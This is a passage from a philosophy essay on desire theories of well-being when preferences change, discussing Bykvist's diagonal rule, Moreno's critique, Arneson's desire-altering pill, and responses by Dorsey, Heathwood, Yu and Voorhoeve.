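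People can also have views about whether such a change would be good, which is why Pettigrew considers the utility a person assigns to having certain utilities. The decision theorist James Joyce objects to Richard Bradley's formula, in which the desirability of X on the supposition that A is v(X and A) − v(A), so A itself has a desirability of zero once one supposes it. Joyce thinks that things can still be good or bad when we suppose or know that they will happen, and he would use v(X and A) without the subtraction. On the supposition of cold water, Leo's figures are then −6 for swimming and −2 for staying ashore, instead of −2 and 2. The order and the gap are the same, but Joyce's figures also reflect that cold water is bad news.

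The difference is more striking for the woman of thirty. When she supposes that she will become a liar, Richard Bradley's measure compares what might happen then but leaves out how much she dreads becoming one, which Joyce's measure includes. Joyce argues that we need such figures to choose between acts, because choosing involves comparing how things stand under different suppositions. In his example, someone is choosing between birdwatching and surfing without knowing whether a friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit.

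In *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (2022), Richard Bradley replies that we can make this choice by comparing the whole situations we expect each act to bring about, as they look to us now, without comparing across suppositions. He accepts that Joyce's measure is coherent and that people can make comparisons across suppositions, but he doubts that a theory can start from them, since people need at least rough desirabilities before they can make such comparisons. The woman's dread also remains on his account, as the low desirability she now gives to becoming a liar.

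He also has a reason for the subtraction that concerns changing preferences. Someone who decides to get fit may come to like the idea of a long walk to work without changing their mind about whether they would like to phone their mother on the way if they walked. On Joyce's measure, the desirability of the phone call given the walk rises just because the walk has become more attractive. The subtraction removes this effect, so we can say that the person's attitude to the walk has changed but their attitude to the phone call given the walk has not.

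Both philosophers measure desirability from the standpoint the person has at the time. For the young nobleman, losing his ideals is bad by his present figures, and keeping the land makes it worse, but perhaps neither is bad by his figures in middle age. The dispute over subtraction does not affect which set of figures to use.

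## Bykvist's marriage and career choices: when the choice sets the preference

Leo was going to lose his taste for swimming whatever he decided that afternoon, but Maria would come to dislike crowds only if she moved to the village. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) gives two more examples of preferences that, like Maria's, depend on the choice.

A philosopher can take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. Whichever life he chooses, he will come to prefer it to the other and be glad he chose it.

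Someone is wondering whether to marry. If they marry, they will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that their own marriage falls short, and prefer to be single. If they stay single, they will be less demanding and will prefer to be married.

Both of them want to know which life would be better for them, but the preferences that are supposed to settle this depend on which life they choose. Mixed theories can face the same difficulty. Bykvist points out that if married and single life are equally worthwhile, a theorist who lets the person's preference break the tie still has to decide which preference to use.

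### The grid

Bykvist represents such cases with a grid. Each row gives the attitudes a person would have in one possible life, and each column gives the attitudes towards one possible life. A positive number means that the person favours the life, a negative number that they disfavour it, and zero that they are neutral. Here are his figures for a choice like the philosopher's, with labels added:

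| | Attitude to the Oxford life | Attitude to the Swedish life |
|---|---|---|
| If he moves to Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| If he moves to Sweden | 6 | 8 |

And for a choice like the unmarried person's:

| | Attitude to married life | Attitude to single life |
|---|---|---|
| If they marry | −2 | 0 |
| If they stay single | 8 | 6 |

The grid separates favouring something from merely preferring it to the alternative. Most people prefer not having a headache to having one, but feel neutral about its absence. If getting what one prefers were always a positive good, people could improve their lives just by acquiring an aversion to headaches they were never going to have.

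For simplicity, Bykvist assumes that the possible lives are equally long, that the person has an attitude to each life as a whole, and that these attitudes are coherent and stay the same throughout a life. He does not yet assume that numbers in different rows are comparable, so an 8 in one row and a 6 in another need not mean that one possible self feels more strongly than the other.

### Two principles that conflict

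Bykvist argues that changing preferences can make a desire theory contradict itself. His example consists only of numbers, but this story fits them. Nora is deciding whether to emigrate. If she stays, she will be neutral about life at home and dislike the idea of living abroad. If she leaves, she will become more enthusiastic about most things and like her life abroad, but she will think that life at home would have been better still.

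| | Attitude to life at home | Attitude to life abroad |
|---|---|---|
| If she stays | 0 | −2 |
| If she leaves | 8 | 6 |

Desire theorists have reason to accept both of these principles:

- World-Bound Well-Being: a life is good for someone if and only if they would favour it while living it.
- Dominance: if someone would prefer one life to another whichever of the two they were living, the life they prefer is better for them.

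World-Bound Well-Being implies that life abroad is good for Nora, because she would favour it while living it, and that life at home is not good for her, because she would be neutral about it. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than one that is, so life at home is not better for her than life abroad. But Dominance implies that life at home is better for her, because she would prefer it whether she stayed (0 against −2) or left (8 against 6). These three claims are therefore inconsistent.

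The argument uses only the signs of the numbers and their order within each row, so even someone who doubts that we can compare the feelings of Nora's two possible selves has to give up one of the principles.

### Answers that Bykvist rejects

Bykvist accepts that full information would make Nora's preferences agree if they were conditional on their own persistence. If she left, she might learn that she would have felt neutral about life at home, and stop thinking she would have been better off there. But she might prefer life at home because she thinks people ought to live near their ageing parents, and learning that she would be neutral about it need not change that preference.

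Another response is to make well-being relative to a set of attitudes. Both lives are good for Nora relative to the attitudes she would have if she left, and neither is good for her relative to those she would have if she stayed. This is consistent, but Bykvist wants to know what is good for her, not what is good according to one set of attitudes. He calls relativising a last resort and says little more against it. A relativist could reply that there is no further fact about what is good for her, though this would not help Nora decide.

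We could also judge by the preferences the person actually ends up with. For the philosopher, the Oxford life is better if he goes to Oxford, and the Swedish life is better if he goes to Sweden. Bykvist objects that this makes deliberation pointless. The philosopher would have to know which choice he will make before he could find out which is right, and if he already believes he will go to Oxford, he has nothing left to decide. One could instead recommend any option the person would prefer after choosing it, but this permits the philosopher to choose either option and leaves the unmarried person with no permitted option.

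Bricker, who wrote about such choices before Bykvist, objects to judging them by the preferences they produce. Suppose a man could take a pill that makes him the willing slave of a wicked master and permanently biases him towards whatever actually happens, so that he always prefers his own life to any other he might have led. His life is miserable by his own standards, yet if we judge by the preferences he ends up with, taking the pill was the perfect choice. Bricker concludes that preferring one's own life to the alternatives does not show that one chose prudently.

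A variant judges every possible life by the preferences people actually have. Bykvist objects that this gives no way to compare the lives a child who was never conceived could have had, since that child has no actual preferences. It also judges a life in which someone would have become a very different person by tastes they would not have had in that life.

Economists often prefer to give up World-Bound Well-Being and keep Dominance, because they only compare lives with each other and doubt that a life is good or bad in absolute terms. Bykvist replies with an example of a person who has two possible lives. If they lived the first, they would hate both lives equally (−20 each), and if they lived the second, they would love both equally (20 each). They would never prefer either life to the other, so a theory based only on preferences implies that the lives are equally good, even though the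 person would hate the first life if they lived it and love the second if they lived that one.

Dominance can also lead in a circle. Suppose someone ranks three possible lives as follows, from best to worst:

| Life being lived | Ranking |
|---|---|
| A | C, A, B |
| B | A, B, C |
| C | B, C, A |

This person prefers A to B when living either of them, B to C when living either of those, and C to A when living either of those. The person's ranking in each life is coherent, but dominance makes A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, so it can't be used to choose the best life.

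Adding up each column would avoid the circle by scoring a life according to how the person would feel about it in every life open to them. But then a life they could have led but didn't can change the result. Suppose they would rate A at 0 and B at 20 whichever of the two they led. B is clearly better. If a third life, C, is also open to them, and in it they would rate A at 50 and B at 5, the totals become 50 for A and 45 for B. A now beats B, although C has added only the ratings they would give A and B while leading neither.

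Bricker also considers adding up the views of all one's possible selves, because most of them would disapprove of extreme changes to one's character. He rejects the idea because, for every mistake one might have made, there is a possible self who made it. He calls these selves "a pretty shabby lot" and sees no reason why his prudence should depend on what they think of his life.

### The diagonal rule

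Bykvist's own answer, the diagonal rule, is to compare how much people would favour each life while living it. On the grid, these are the numbers on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Nora would rate life at home 0 and life abroad 6, so life abroad is better for her. On the figures above, the philosopher does better in Sweden (8 against 0), and the unmarried person does better to stay single (6 against −2), even though they will then wish to be married.

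The rule keeps World-Bound Well-Being and gives up Dominance. How someone would feel about a life they never led does not affect how good that life is for them. Bykvist (2010), in *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, therefore accepts that one life can be better for a person than another even if they would not rank it higher while living it.

In Nora's case, both of her possible selves prefer life at home, and the rule overrides that preference. I don't think this is as bad as it sounds.

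When Nora lives abroad, she rates life at home at 8, but her enthusiasm for it came from leaving, and she would not have felt it if she had stayed. If she prefers life at home because she thinks she should have stayed near her parents, she may be right about that and still be better off abroad.

Bricker reached much the same rule earlier. In his example, a would-be philosopher can either take the only post on offer, in the Black Hills of Wyoming, or give up philosophy and drive a taxi in New York. He hates the idea of country life, and if he stays in New York he always will. If he moves, he will come to prefer rodeos to symphonies and will be far more satisfied than he would have been driving a taxi. Bricker thinks moving is the prudent choice.

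The two versions differ over attitudes from before the choice. Bykvist sets aside conflicts across time by assuming that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life. Taken literally, this can't be true of Nora, because both of her possible lives include the years before she decides. Bricker instead averages a person's ratings over the whole of each life. Suppose, with invented figures, that the philosopher lives to seventy, rates the Wyoming life at −4 until he moves and at 8 afterwards, and would rate the taxi driver's life at 2 throughout. If he moves at thirty, the Wyoming life averages (30 × −4 + 40 × 8) / 70, or about 2.9, so he should go. If he moves at fifty-five, it averages about −1.4, so he should stay.

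### Comparing possible selves

The diagonal rule compares numbers from different rows, so unlike the contradiction, it needs a way to compare the attitudes of different possible selves. Bykvist sees no difficulty in this when one self favours their life and the other is neutral or dislikes theirs. All three grids above are of this kind, so the rule can settle them without measuring how strong anyone's feelings are.

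People choosing between careers would often like either one. Suppose someone would rate one life at 5 if they lived it, and another at 10 if they lived that one instead. The second seems better, but only if the two selves share a scale, and the unit is as arbitrary here as it was for Maria's March and August selves. Bykvist replies that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He adds that we can define how much someone favours a life by how strongly they prefer it to something they feel neutral about. Economists who compare the strength of preferences across possible selves therefore also need to assume a shared scale.

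This is a fair reply to those economists, but it doesn't help against someone who rejects all such comparisons. Everyday comparisons are also most convincing when the difference is large, and they give little reason to think there is always an exact answer when two possible selves are both fairly content.

The rule has another worrying feature, which is that it seems to reward turning oneself into someone who is easily pleased.

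### McKerlie on regret

The unmarried person who stays single will wish they had married, and the diagonal rule does not count this wish separately. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, had already defended the idea that only a person's attitudes to a life while living it matter to prudence. In his reply, *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’*, Dennis McKerlie (2007) agrees that prudence recommends creating whichever future self will have the higher well-being, but thinks regret affects how high a person's well-being is. In his example, a man is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets never having written a book that did justice to his best ideas.

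Bykvist accepts that the regret matters but argues that the rule already counts it. The rule uses the man's attitude to his life as a whole, which includes the regret. If the regret spoils his life, he will favour that life less, so a separate deduction for regret would count it twice.

Bykvist also shows what can go wrong if we score a life by how much the person favours it while living it, minus the amount by which they would rate the best alternative higher. Suppose someone would rate life A at 0 and life B at 20 whichever of these they led. If they led B, they would also rate a blissful third life at 100, but if they led A, they would rate it at 0. A then scores 0 − 20 = −20, and B scores 20 − 80 = −60. So B scores lower than A, even though the person would favour B and be indifferent to A whichever they led. The third life need not be possible for them to produce this result.

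A more modest proposal is to use regret only to break ties. Suppose someone would rate either of two lives at 5 while living it, but in one of them would think the other deserved a 10. Many people would choose the life without that thought. On Bykvist's view, the lives are equally good, because the 5 already reflects any discontent. If the person suffers from the thought and still rates the life at 5, something else in it must make up for the suffering.

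One could say instead that an unfulfilled preference makes a life worse even if it causes no unpleasant feelings. Bykvist replies that a person living their favourite of many possible lives still has unfulfilled preferences, such as preferring their second choice to their third, and these can't make the life worse. We could count only preferences for lives the person ranks above their own, but he writes that "the absence of a good does not make a bad" and sees no reason why missing such a life should be bad for someone it does not trouble.

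### The same grid across time

Bykvist's later paper on well-being across time uses the grid for different periods of one life. The rows now show when a person has an attitude, and the columns show which period it is about. Nagel's young man, who loves adventure and grows to love tranquillity, might look like this:

| | Attitude to youth | Attitude to old age |
|---|---|---|
| When young | 4 | 1 |
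| When old | 1 | 2 |

Under diagonalism, Bykvist's version of the diagonal rule for periods, the man's youth (4) was better for him than his old age (2). This comparison covers how well each part of his life went, not what he should choose.

Bykvist gives two main arguments for the rule. The first is that a period of someone's life is good for them only if it engages them at the time. The second is that the rule still works when people cannot imagine the other parts of their lives. A young child may have no view about being an adult, and may not remember being a young child once grown up, but we can still compare how much the person likes their life at each age.

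Ignoring people's attitudes to other periods of their lives altogether would be implausible. Bykvist imagines someone who has a hard childhood, longs for a fulfilling future and eventually gets it. He also imagines an author who finishes a great work and falls into a coma just before its publication. In each case, getting what the person wanted seems to make the life better. McKerlie's example of an artist who was too depressed to value her achievements, but values them when she is older, also supports counting such attitudes.

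Bykvist counts such attitudes when judging the life as a whole, but not when judging any one period of it. The child's hardship was no less bad because a good future was coming, but the life is better because the wish came true. This works only if, as Bykvist thinks, what is good is the combination of wanting something and getting it, not the attitude or the wanted thing alone. If the wanting and the getting are years apart, their combination need not belong to any one period.

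He leaves open how much weight these attitudes should get. It might depend on how long the person had them, where they came from, how closely connected the earlier and later selves are, and how worthwhile the thing wanted is. Brandt's religious sceptic is therefore a harder case on this account than on Bykvist's 2003 rule, which gave the old wish to die without a priest no weight. The wish could now count towards the sceptic's life as a whole, though not towards his last hours. Bykvist had already conceded some of the difficulties that McKerlie raised for his theory in *Comments on Dennis McKerlie's ‘Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time’* (2007).

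### Moreno's two questions

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues that Bykvist is wrong to leave attitudes to other periods out of how well each period goes. Her figures for Nagel's young man are:

| | Attitude to adventurous youth | Attitude to quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| When young | 10 | −5 |
| When old | −3 | 7 |

She compares three ways to score each period and names them after the theories Bykvist connects them with. The attitude theory adds up each row, the object theory adds up each column, and the satisfaction theory, which Bykvist favours, uses only the diagonal.

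| | Youth | Old age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude theory | 10 − 5 = 5 | −3 + 7 = 4 | 9 |
| Object theory | 10 − 3 = 7 | −5 + 7 = 2 | 9 |
| Satisfaction theory | 10 | 7 | 17 |

Moreno thinks the attitude and object theories answer different questions, both of them reasonable. Her example is a person who owns a watch and a ring all their life. When young, they love the watch and dislike the ring, but in old age they love the ring and dislike the watch. We can ask how well their possessions suit them when they are young, which means adding up their attitudes at that time. We can also ask how good the ring is for them over their life, which means adding up their attitudes to the ring at different times.

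A period of life can play both roles, because people have attitudes during it and also about it. The attitude theory measures how well off someone is during a period, and the object theory measures how good that period is for them. Moreno insists on this distinction but not on the labels.

The disagreement about whole lives is smaller than it seems. The satisfaction theory's total of 17 leaves out the young man's −5 for old age and the old man's −3 for youth. If Bykvist gave these attitudes full weight in the life as a whole, he would also get 9. The dispute would then be about whether they make either period worse.

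### Real and hypothetical attitudes

Bykvist gives one example against each rival theory. In the first, a person when young rates youth at −2 and old age at 2, and when old rates youth at −4 and old age at 4. The ratings made at each age add up to 0, so on the attitude theory the person is no better off in old age, although they disliked being young and like being old. In the second, a person when young rates youth at −2 and old age at −4, and when old rates youth at 2 and old age at 4. The two ratings of each period add up to 0, so on the object theory old age is no better for them than youth.

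Moreno replies that we can use both measures. In the first example, the columns add up to −6 and 6, so old age is better for the person even if they are not better off in it. In the second, the rows add up to −6 and 6, so they are better off in old age even though it is not better for them as a period. Her reply works for any life with just two periods, because the gap between the diagonal scores is the average of the gaps on her two measures. On her figures for the young man, old age is 1 worse on the attitude theory, 5 worse on the object theory and 3 worse on the diagonal. So if the later period of such a life scores higher on the diagonal, it also scores higher on at least one of her measures.

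She also tries to explain why Bykvist's verdicts seem so obvious. Suppose the person loses the watch when young and gets the ring only when old. If the young person rates the ring at −5, they could mean that they would dislike having a ring now. That attitude is hypothetical, and getting the ring in old age doesn't frustrate it. Or they could mean that they dislike the fact that they will have a ring when they are old. Moreno thinks many attitudes about other times are of the hypothetical kind. Someone who likes grapes but expects to stop liking them probably doesn't care whether they eat grapes in old age.

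When the attitudes are hypothetical, the young and old selves do not disagree, and Moreno accepts that only the diagonal matters. But if the young person actually minds about the later ring, Moreno thinks it is arbitrary to ignore this when asking how well off they are when young. She suggests that we find the diagonal rule plausible because we think of hypothetical attitudes even when the examples are about real ones.

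This probably explains some of the rule's appeal, but it does not explain away the case of the child with the hard childhood. Two children could suffer equally, have the same hopes, and both really care about the future, but only one might later get the life they hoped for. On the attitude theory, that child is better off during childhood, though nothing in the two childhoods is different. Moreno imagines a young person saying that the hope of better times made life worth living. But hope comforts both children equally, so it can't be why one of them is better off.

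### Does it matter when the wanted thing happens?

Bykvist does not appear to have published a reply to Moreno, but Choo's paper on desire and temporal well-being bears on her charge of arbitrariness. On Choo's view, a desire benefits no one until the wanted thing has happened. If we treat harms the same way, the young man's dislike of old age can't make his youth worse, because old age has not happened yet, but the old man's dislike of his youth can make his old age worse. Youth then scores 10, as Bykvist says, and old age scores 4, as Moreno's attitude theory implies.

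Bruckner argues that later events can affect how well off someone was earlier. A shooting counts as a killing only if the victim dies, perhaps much later. Similarly, a wish might count as fulfilled from the start if its object eventually comes about. Choo replies with the example of Eve, who in 2025 wants to become pregnant in 2026, and does. If a truth about the future were enough to fulfil a wish now, it is hard to see why the wish itself could not also lie in the future. It was already true in 1999 that Eve would have this wish and that it would come true, but nobody thinks it was fulfilled in 1999.

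Moreno has a stronger case about attitudes to the past. Desire theorists generally accept that distance in space doesn't matter. In Choo's example, a man in Singapore is worse off if his wife is unfaithful on the moon, even if he never finds out. Choo argues that distance in time should not matter either. Ben Bradley disagrees, because we talk about how well someone is doing at a time but not at a place. Choo replies that this difference concerns when a benefit occurs, not whether a desire and its object can be far apart.

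Bykvist can also allow for the old man's regret by appealing to a present wish. If the old man feels bad about his youth and wants not to, that wish is unfulfilled, which makes his old age worse on the diagonal rule too. Bykvist answers McKerlie in a similar way. He and Choo still disagree about Helen, the singer. Choo thinks she is better off at fifty if she sang well at university. On Bykvist's view, singing well then can make her life as a whole better, but not her life at fifty.

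Moreno uses two examples to show that her questions are useful. In one, we choose whether to create a person with a certain life or with a longer version that has one extra period and one extra change of values. She thinks the choice depends on how good the extra period would be for the person, as measured by the object theory. But the extra self would also have attitudes to the other periods, and these affect the total. Her measure gives the whole difference only if those attitudes add up to zero.

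In the other example, someone wants to comfort a friend when the friend is worst off, and Moreno would use the attitude theory to find that time. On this theory, with Bykvist's figures of −2 and 2 in youth and −4 and 4 in old age, the friend is equally badly off in both periods, so there would be no reason to visit during the unhappy youth instead of the happy old age. Moreno could say that memories of the bad years distress the friend in old age. If so, comfort would help then too, but the friend's later happiness is no comfort during the unhappy years.

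Even if Moreno is right about periods, her argument does not obviously threaten the diagonal rule for choices. The young person's dislike of a later ring counts because they really will own one. But if Nora emigrates, her life at home never happens, so her high opinion of it, unlike her attitudes to the life she leads, cannot match or fail to match anything real.

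## Arneson's pill: satisfaction gained by changing the desire

Under the diagonal rule, people can do better by becoming easier to please. The philosopher Richard Arneson gives an extreme example in *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006). He imagines that he is married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would instantly remove these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These things are easy to get, so the pill would increase the satisfaction of his desires over his lifetime.

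Most people would refuse it, and not only for Sam's sake. With invented figures, Arneson's attitudes might look like this:

| | Attitude to his present life | Attitude to life on the pill |
|---|---|---|
| If he refuses | 8 | −5 |
| If he takes it | 0 | 10 |

The diagonal rule compares 8 with 10 and so favours the pill. Heathwood's early proposal, that getting something benefits people only while they want it, has the same result if Arneson's new desires are strong enough. Bricker's lifetime average also counts the years before the pill. If Arneson takes it at forty and dies at eighty, life on the pill averages (40 × −5 + 40 × 10) / 80 = 2.5, which is less than 8, so by this rule he should refuse. The average would favour the pill only if the 10 were raised above 21.

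If he counts only the desires he has when offered the pill, he compares 8 with −5 and should refuse, however contented the pill would make him. By the same rule, if someone had already slipped him the pill, he should refuse an antidote. Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, points out that people who stop wanting something also stop pursuing it, and so are less likely to get it. Judged by present desires, almost any change of desire therefore looks like a mistake, even outgrowing one's childhood desires.

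### Changing the world or changing the desire

We can satisfy people's preferences by changing what they have or by changing what they prefer. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* gives the example of Ann, who has a banana but would prefer an apple. We can give her an apple or make her prefer the banana. If all that matters is that the world matches her desire, the two methods are equally good.

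Forrester imagines neurosurgery that makes people want whatever actually happens. Afterwards, they are delighted with everything and never try to change anything. On the simplest desire-fulfilment theory, nobody could be better off than these people.

Yet changing a desire is sometimes sensible. In another of Zinke's examples, a teenage girl longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons will improve. Her parents do well to interest her in painting or sport. Other cases are more troubling. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when they have adjusted to what people can get, as when Aesop's fox decides that the grapes out of his reach are sour. A woman whose family kept her out of school may say that she never wanted an education, and if we go only by what she wants, we have to conclude that she has lost nothing.

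Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy the preferences people already have, and change them only if we cannot. This would rule out Arneson's pill, since the person who would take it can have the life he wants, and it would allow the parents to encourage painting. But it would also count against sending a child to school if she would rather play all day, because that wish is easy to satisfy. Zinke adds that the rule has no obvious justification if only total satisfaction matters. Its appeal seems to come from a separate concern for people's autonomy.

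### Counting only desires that exist either way

A desire theorist could ignore choice-dependent desires. Arneson's taste for television would then give him no reason to take the pill, because he will never have that taste if he refuses.

Ben Bradley's *The Worst Time to Die* (2008) gives a counterexample to the view that choice-dependent desires don't count. Mikey has no interest in a certain food, but Jane persuades him to try it, and he likes it. He now wants to be eating it and is eating it, yet the view implies that trying it did him no good.

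A blog post, *Acquired Tastes and Necessary Interests* (2019), replies that Mikey probably wanted pleasure all along, and the food gives him some. But Arneson presumably wants pleasure too, and the pill would give him plenty. So the restriction rules out the pill only if he cares less about pleasure than about everything he would lose. Most people probably do, so the restriction can allow the new food and still rule out the pill.

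Education is a harder case for the restriction. Suppose that a girl who would rather play than learn to read would come to love novels if she went to school. Reading will help her get things she will want in any case, such as a job, and she will enjoy the novels. But if she doesn't yet care about understanding other people's lives, the restriction gives no weight to her later satisfaction at having learnt to do so. The blog post's view would avoid this difficulty because it rejects desire theories altogether and treats pleasure as good whether or not anyone wants it.

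Dale Dorsey applies a similar restriction to reasons for action rather than to well-being. In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2019), he describes Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests and become one, or take a pill that will make her prefer to stay a pilot. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way, but he thinks taking the pill would be a mistake. On his view, prudent people pursue what is good for them, and what is good for Faith depends on what she values. The pill would change what she values without getting her anything she values. In *A Theory of Prudence*, he argues that a fact can't count in favour of an act if it becomes a reason only because the person performs it.

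This lets Dorsey reject Arneson's pill without claiming that life on it would be worse. But his account also rejects too much. Yu's *Hidden Desires* (2022) describes someone who prefers Japanese food but would love Burmese food far more after trying it. This person seems to have some reason to try Burmese food. Someone with no musical talent who wants to be a violinist also seems to have a reason to start wanting to be an engineer, if that would make them much better off.

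*From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change…* (Heathwood 2024) adds the case of Steven, who is too depressed to care what weather he lives in, now or later. Either of two drugs would cure him, but one would make him prefer cold weather and the other warm. Whichever he takes, he will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold. He should clearly take the drug that will make him like the cold, but his only reason is a preference he will have only if he takes it.

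Heathwood concludes that Faith has just as much reason to take her pill as to become an astronaut. He thinks people are misled because they dislike mind-altering pills, because her ambition is an old one, and because being an astronaut seems a greater achievement than being a pilot. So he describes Riesen, who has to paint his new house white or grey. Riesen prefers white, but would prefer grey if he thought about it a little longer, and he will always be glad of whichever he picks. On Dorsey's account, Riesen should choose white at once, but it doesn't seem to matter what he does.

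Arneson's story has all three features too, and his pill promises more satisfaction than his present life, so Heathwood's reasoning seems to support taking it. But Riesen doesn't mind which colour he comes to prefer, whereas Arneson minds very much whether he goes on loving Sam.

### Caring about what one wants

Voorhoeve's distinction between limited and extended preferences, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, explains this difference. A person's limited preferences rank situations on the assumption that their preferences stay the same. Their extended preferences also rank situations in which those preferences differ. If a hedonist now wants fish on her birthday but will want steak by then, only her limited preferences change. She ranks dinners by pleasure throughout, so she can agree now that she should have steak. Voorhoeve thinks changes of preference are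 a problem only when extended preferences change.

His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's values. Paul thinks a life devoted to art is superior, however successful the alternative. Voorhoeve puts his possible lives on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, as judged by the preferences he has at a given time:

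| | As a struggling artist | As a successful banker |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by his artist's preferences | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Judged by his banker's preferences | Not stated | 1 |

If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, becoming a banker makes him better off, 1 against 0.8. This ignores his interest in having the preferences he wants to have, which Voorhoeve considers essential to being committed to anything. If we judge by his present preferences, becoming a banker makes him worse off. But if we keep using those preferences after he has become a contented banker, we must say that he would benefit from turning back into an artist, even though he would then disagree.

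Compromises have similar problems. Suppose Paul was an artist for thirty years and has been a banker for ten, and we average his preferences over time. Evening classes that revive his taste for art might then count as good for him, although he sees no value in them.

Yu tries to fit extended preferences into the ordinary desire theory. Most people want to keep the desires that make them who they are, dislike changing their minds by artificial means, and want their lives to have meaning. If Faith has even one of these hidden desires, her options are no longer equal. Suppose her ambition has a strength of 5 and her wish to keep it a strength of 3. Becoming an astronaut fulfils both, for a total of 8. Taking the pill gives her a new, fulfilled desire of strength 5 but frustrates her wish to keep her ambition, for a total of 2.

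A more thorough pill could also make Faith want to have got rid of her old ambition. If this desire had a strength of 3, the pill would score 5, and if it had a strength of 6, the options would score equally. Yu accepts that Faith should then be neutral as far as prudence goes, though she might still refuse out of self-respect.

The theory handles realistic cases well. It allows acquired tastes, because few people have a deep wish never to like Burmese food, and a child who wants chocolate ice cream rarely minds coming to want vanilla. But it cannot rule out Arneson's pill, because he stipulates that his lifetime satisfaction will increase. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay about his example, notes that this stipulation already takes his hidden desires into account.

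The essay argues that we should not let new desires outweigh the ones they replace, however strong the new ones are. This rule fits the thought that Arneson can't make up to Sam, or to himself, for the loss by becoming very fond of television. But applied strictly, the rule would also prevent a love of novels from outweighing the girl's wish to play. The essay also considers a compromise in which only a large enough gain would justify changing a desire. That would allow most schooling, but also a sufficiently powerful pill.

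### How the desire came about

Some theorists may accept that new desires can count, but only if they arose in the right way. Yu notes that we would worry if our growing appreciation of classical music came from a drug, but not if it came from friends. Yet Steven's drug seems fine, and so does treating his depression, which will change his desires far more than a new taste in weather would.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster contrasts desires that adapt without the person noticing with desires that people deliberately shape. This distinction helps with the case of the fox, who deceives himself. It helps less with Arneson's pill, which he would take deliberately, or with music, which many people come to like without meaning to.

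A better test excludes changes that result from coercion, oppression or a very restricted life. It gives us a reason not to accept the uneducated woman's claim that she has lost nothing. It doesn't exclude the pill, since nobody is forcing Arneson to take it. Voorhoeve rules out coercion, oppression and a very restricted life when he describes Paul, and the conflict remains.

One could also ask whether people endorse the change on reflection. Arneson doesn't before he takes the pill, but the girl who would rather play doesn't endorse school either, and both may be glad afterwards. Still, she can explain what she has learnt to appreciate, whereas he can only report that the pill worked. Mikey has also learnt something, namely what the food tastes like.

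Requiring that people learn something is therefore the most promising test of this kind, since it can reject the pill and accept both school and new food. But after taking the pill, Arneson might have exactly the same desires, and spend his evenings in the same way, as a man who has always loved television and sermons and little else. As a test of well-being, the requirement implies that these evenings are good for the other man but not for Arneson. It is easier to believe that Arneson should not have taken the pill than that he gets nothing out of the evenings that follow.

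Forrester makes a related point about the view that a change of desire is rational only if it makes a person's existing desires more coherent. This view counts against the neurosurgery he describes, but it also counts against growing up, since few adults' desires are a coherent extension of what they wanted at five. It also gives people only a reason to avoid the surgery, because those who have had it would still be better off by the measure of satisfied desires.

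### Goods that do not depend on desire

Forrester's own proposal is that desires can be more or less fitting, as fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. A desire is fitting if its object is worth wanting, and the more fitting it is, the more good satisfying it does the person. What is worth wanting can depend on who wants it, so dog food may be worth wanting for a dog but not for its owner. On this view, education is good for the girl if it teaches her to want better things, and a new taste in food can be as fitting as an old one. The view also explains why the pill seems bad for Arneson. But if satisfying trivial desires still does some good, satisfying enough desires to watch television could outweigh satisfying his desire about Sam.

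Voorhoeve suggests a larger departure, at least for public policy, where people with different values need a shared measure of welfare. He would list goods that most people recognise whatever their values, such as health, leisure, family life, success in one's main endeavours and the means to develop the tastes one wants. Arneson would lose several of these by taking the pill, and children gain several of them from school. Giving the goods the same weights for everyone can misrepresent what a particular person cares about, but Voorhoeve replies that once people's views change, no measure based on preferences fully respects those views either. The list helps less in Paul's case, because he could gain wealth and success as a banker and would lose only a life that he thinks superior.

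Arneson once defended the kind of theory that his pill example challenges. In 1990, he argued that a person's welfare consists in satisfying the preferences they would have after ideal deliberation with full information. He called this conception of the good "an empty basket" for each person to fill. But someone who has taken the pill might reflect calmly, with all the facts, and still want only television, so requiring ideal deliberation does not solve the problem. Arneson now concludes that we should replace the desire-fulfilment theory with an objective list of goods, such as friendship and achievement.

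An objective list theorist can easily reject the pill, approve of education because knowledge is valuable, and approve of Mikey's new food if pleasure is on the list. But the theorist must also say that the man who has always loved television has a life that is going badly, even if he is well informed and wouldn't change anything about it.

The objective list theory also counts Arneson's pill as bad because of what it would make him want, not because it would destroy his attachments. The essay on replaceable attachments changes the example so that the pill would make him leave Sam, his friends and philosophy to read science obsessively. If he gained enough knowledge, an objective list theorist might have to recommend this pill. Or suppose a pill only replaced his love for Sam with an equally deep and happy love for someone else. A long marriage may be worth more than a new romance, but the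 new relationship could last just as long. The list gives him little reason to refuse unless Sam in particular matters, and that is hard to explain without appealing to what Arneson now wants.

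## Pettigrew's decision about adopting a child: weighing present and future selves

Few people would take Arneson's pill, but many make ordinary choices that they expect to change what they care about. Pettigrew struggled for more than a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, which led him to write *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He expected to dislike many things about being a parent, such as having less time for his friends. But he had seen other people become parents and come to value time with their child more than time with their friends, though they liked their friends as much as ever. If he changed in the same way, a parent's life would suit his new values.

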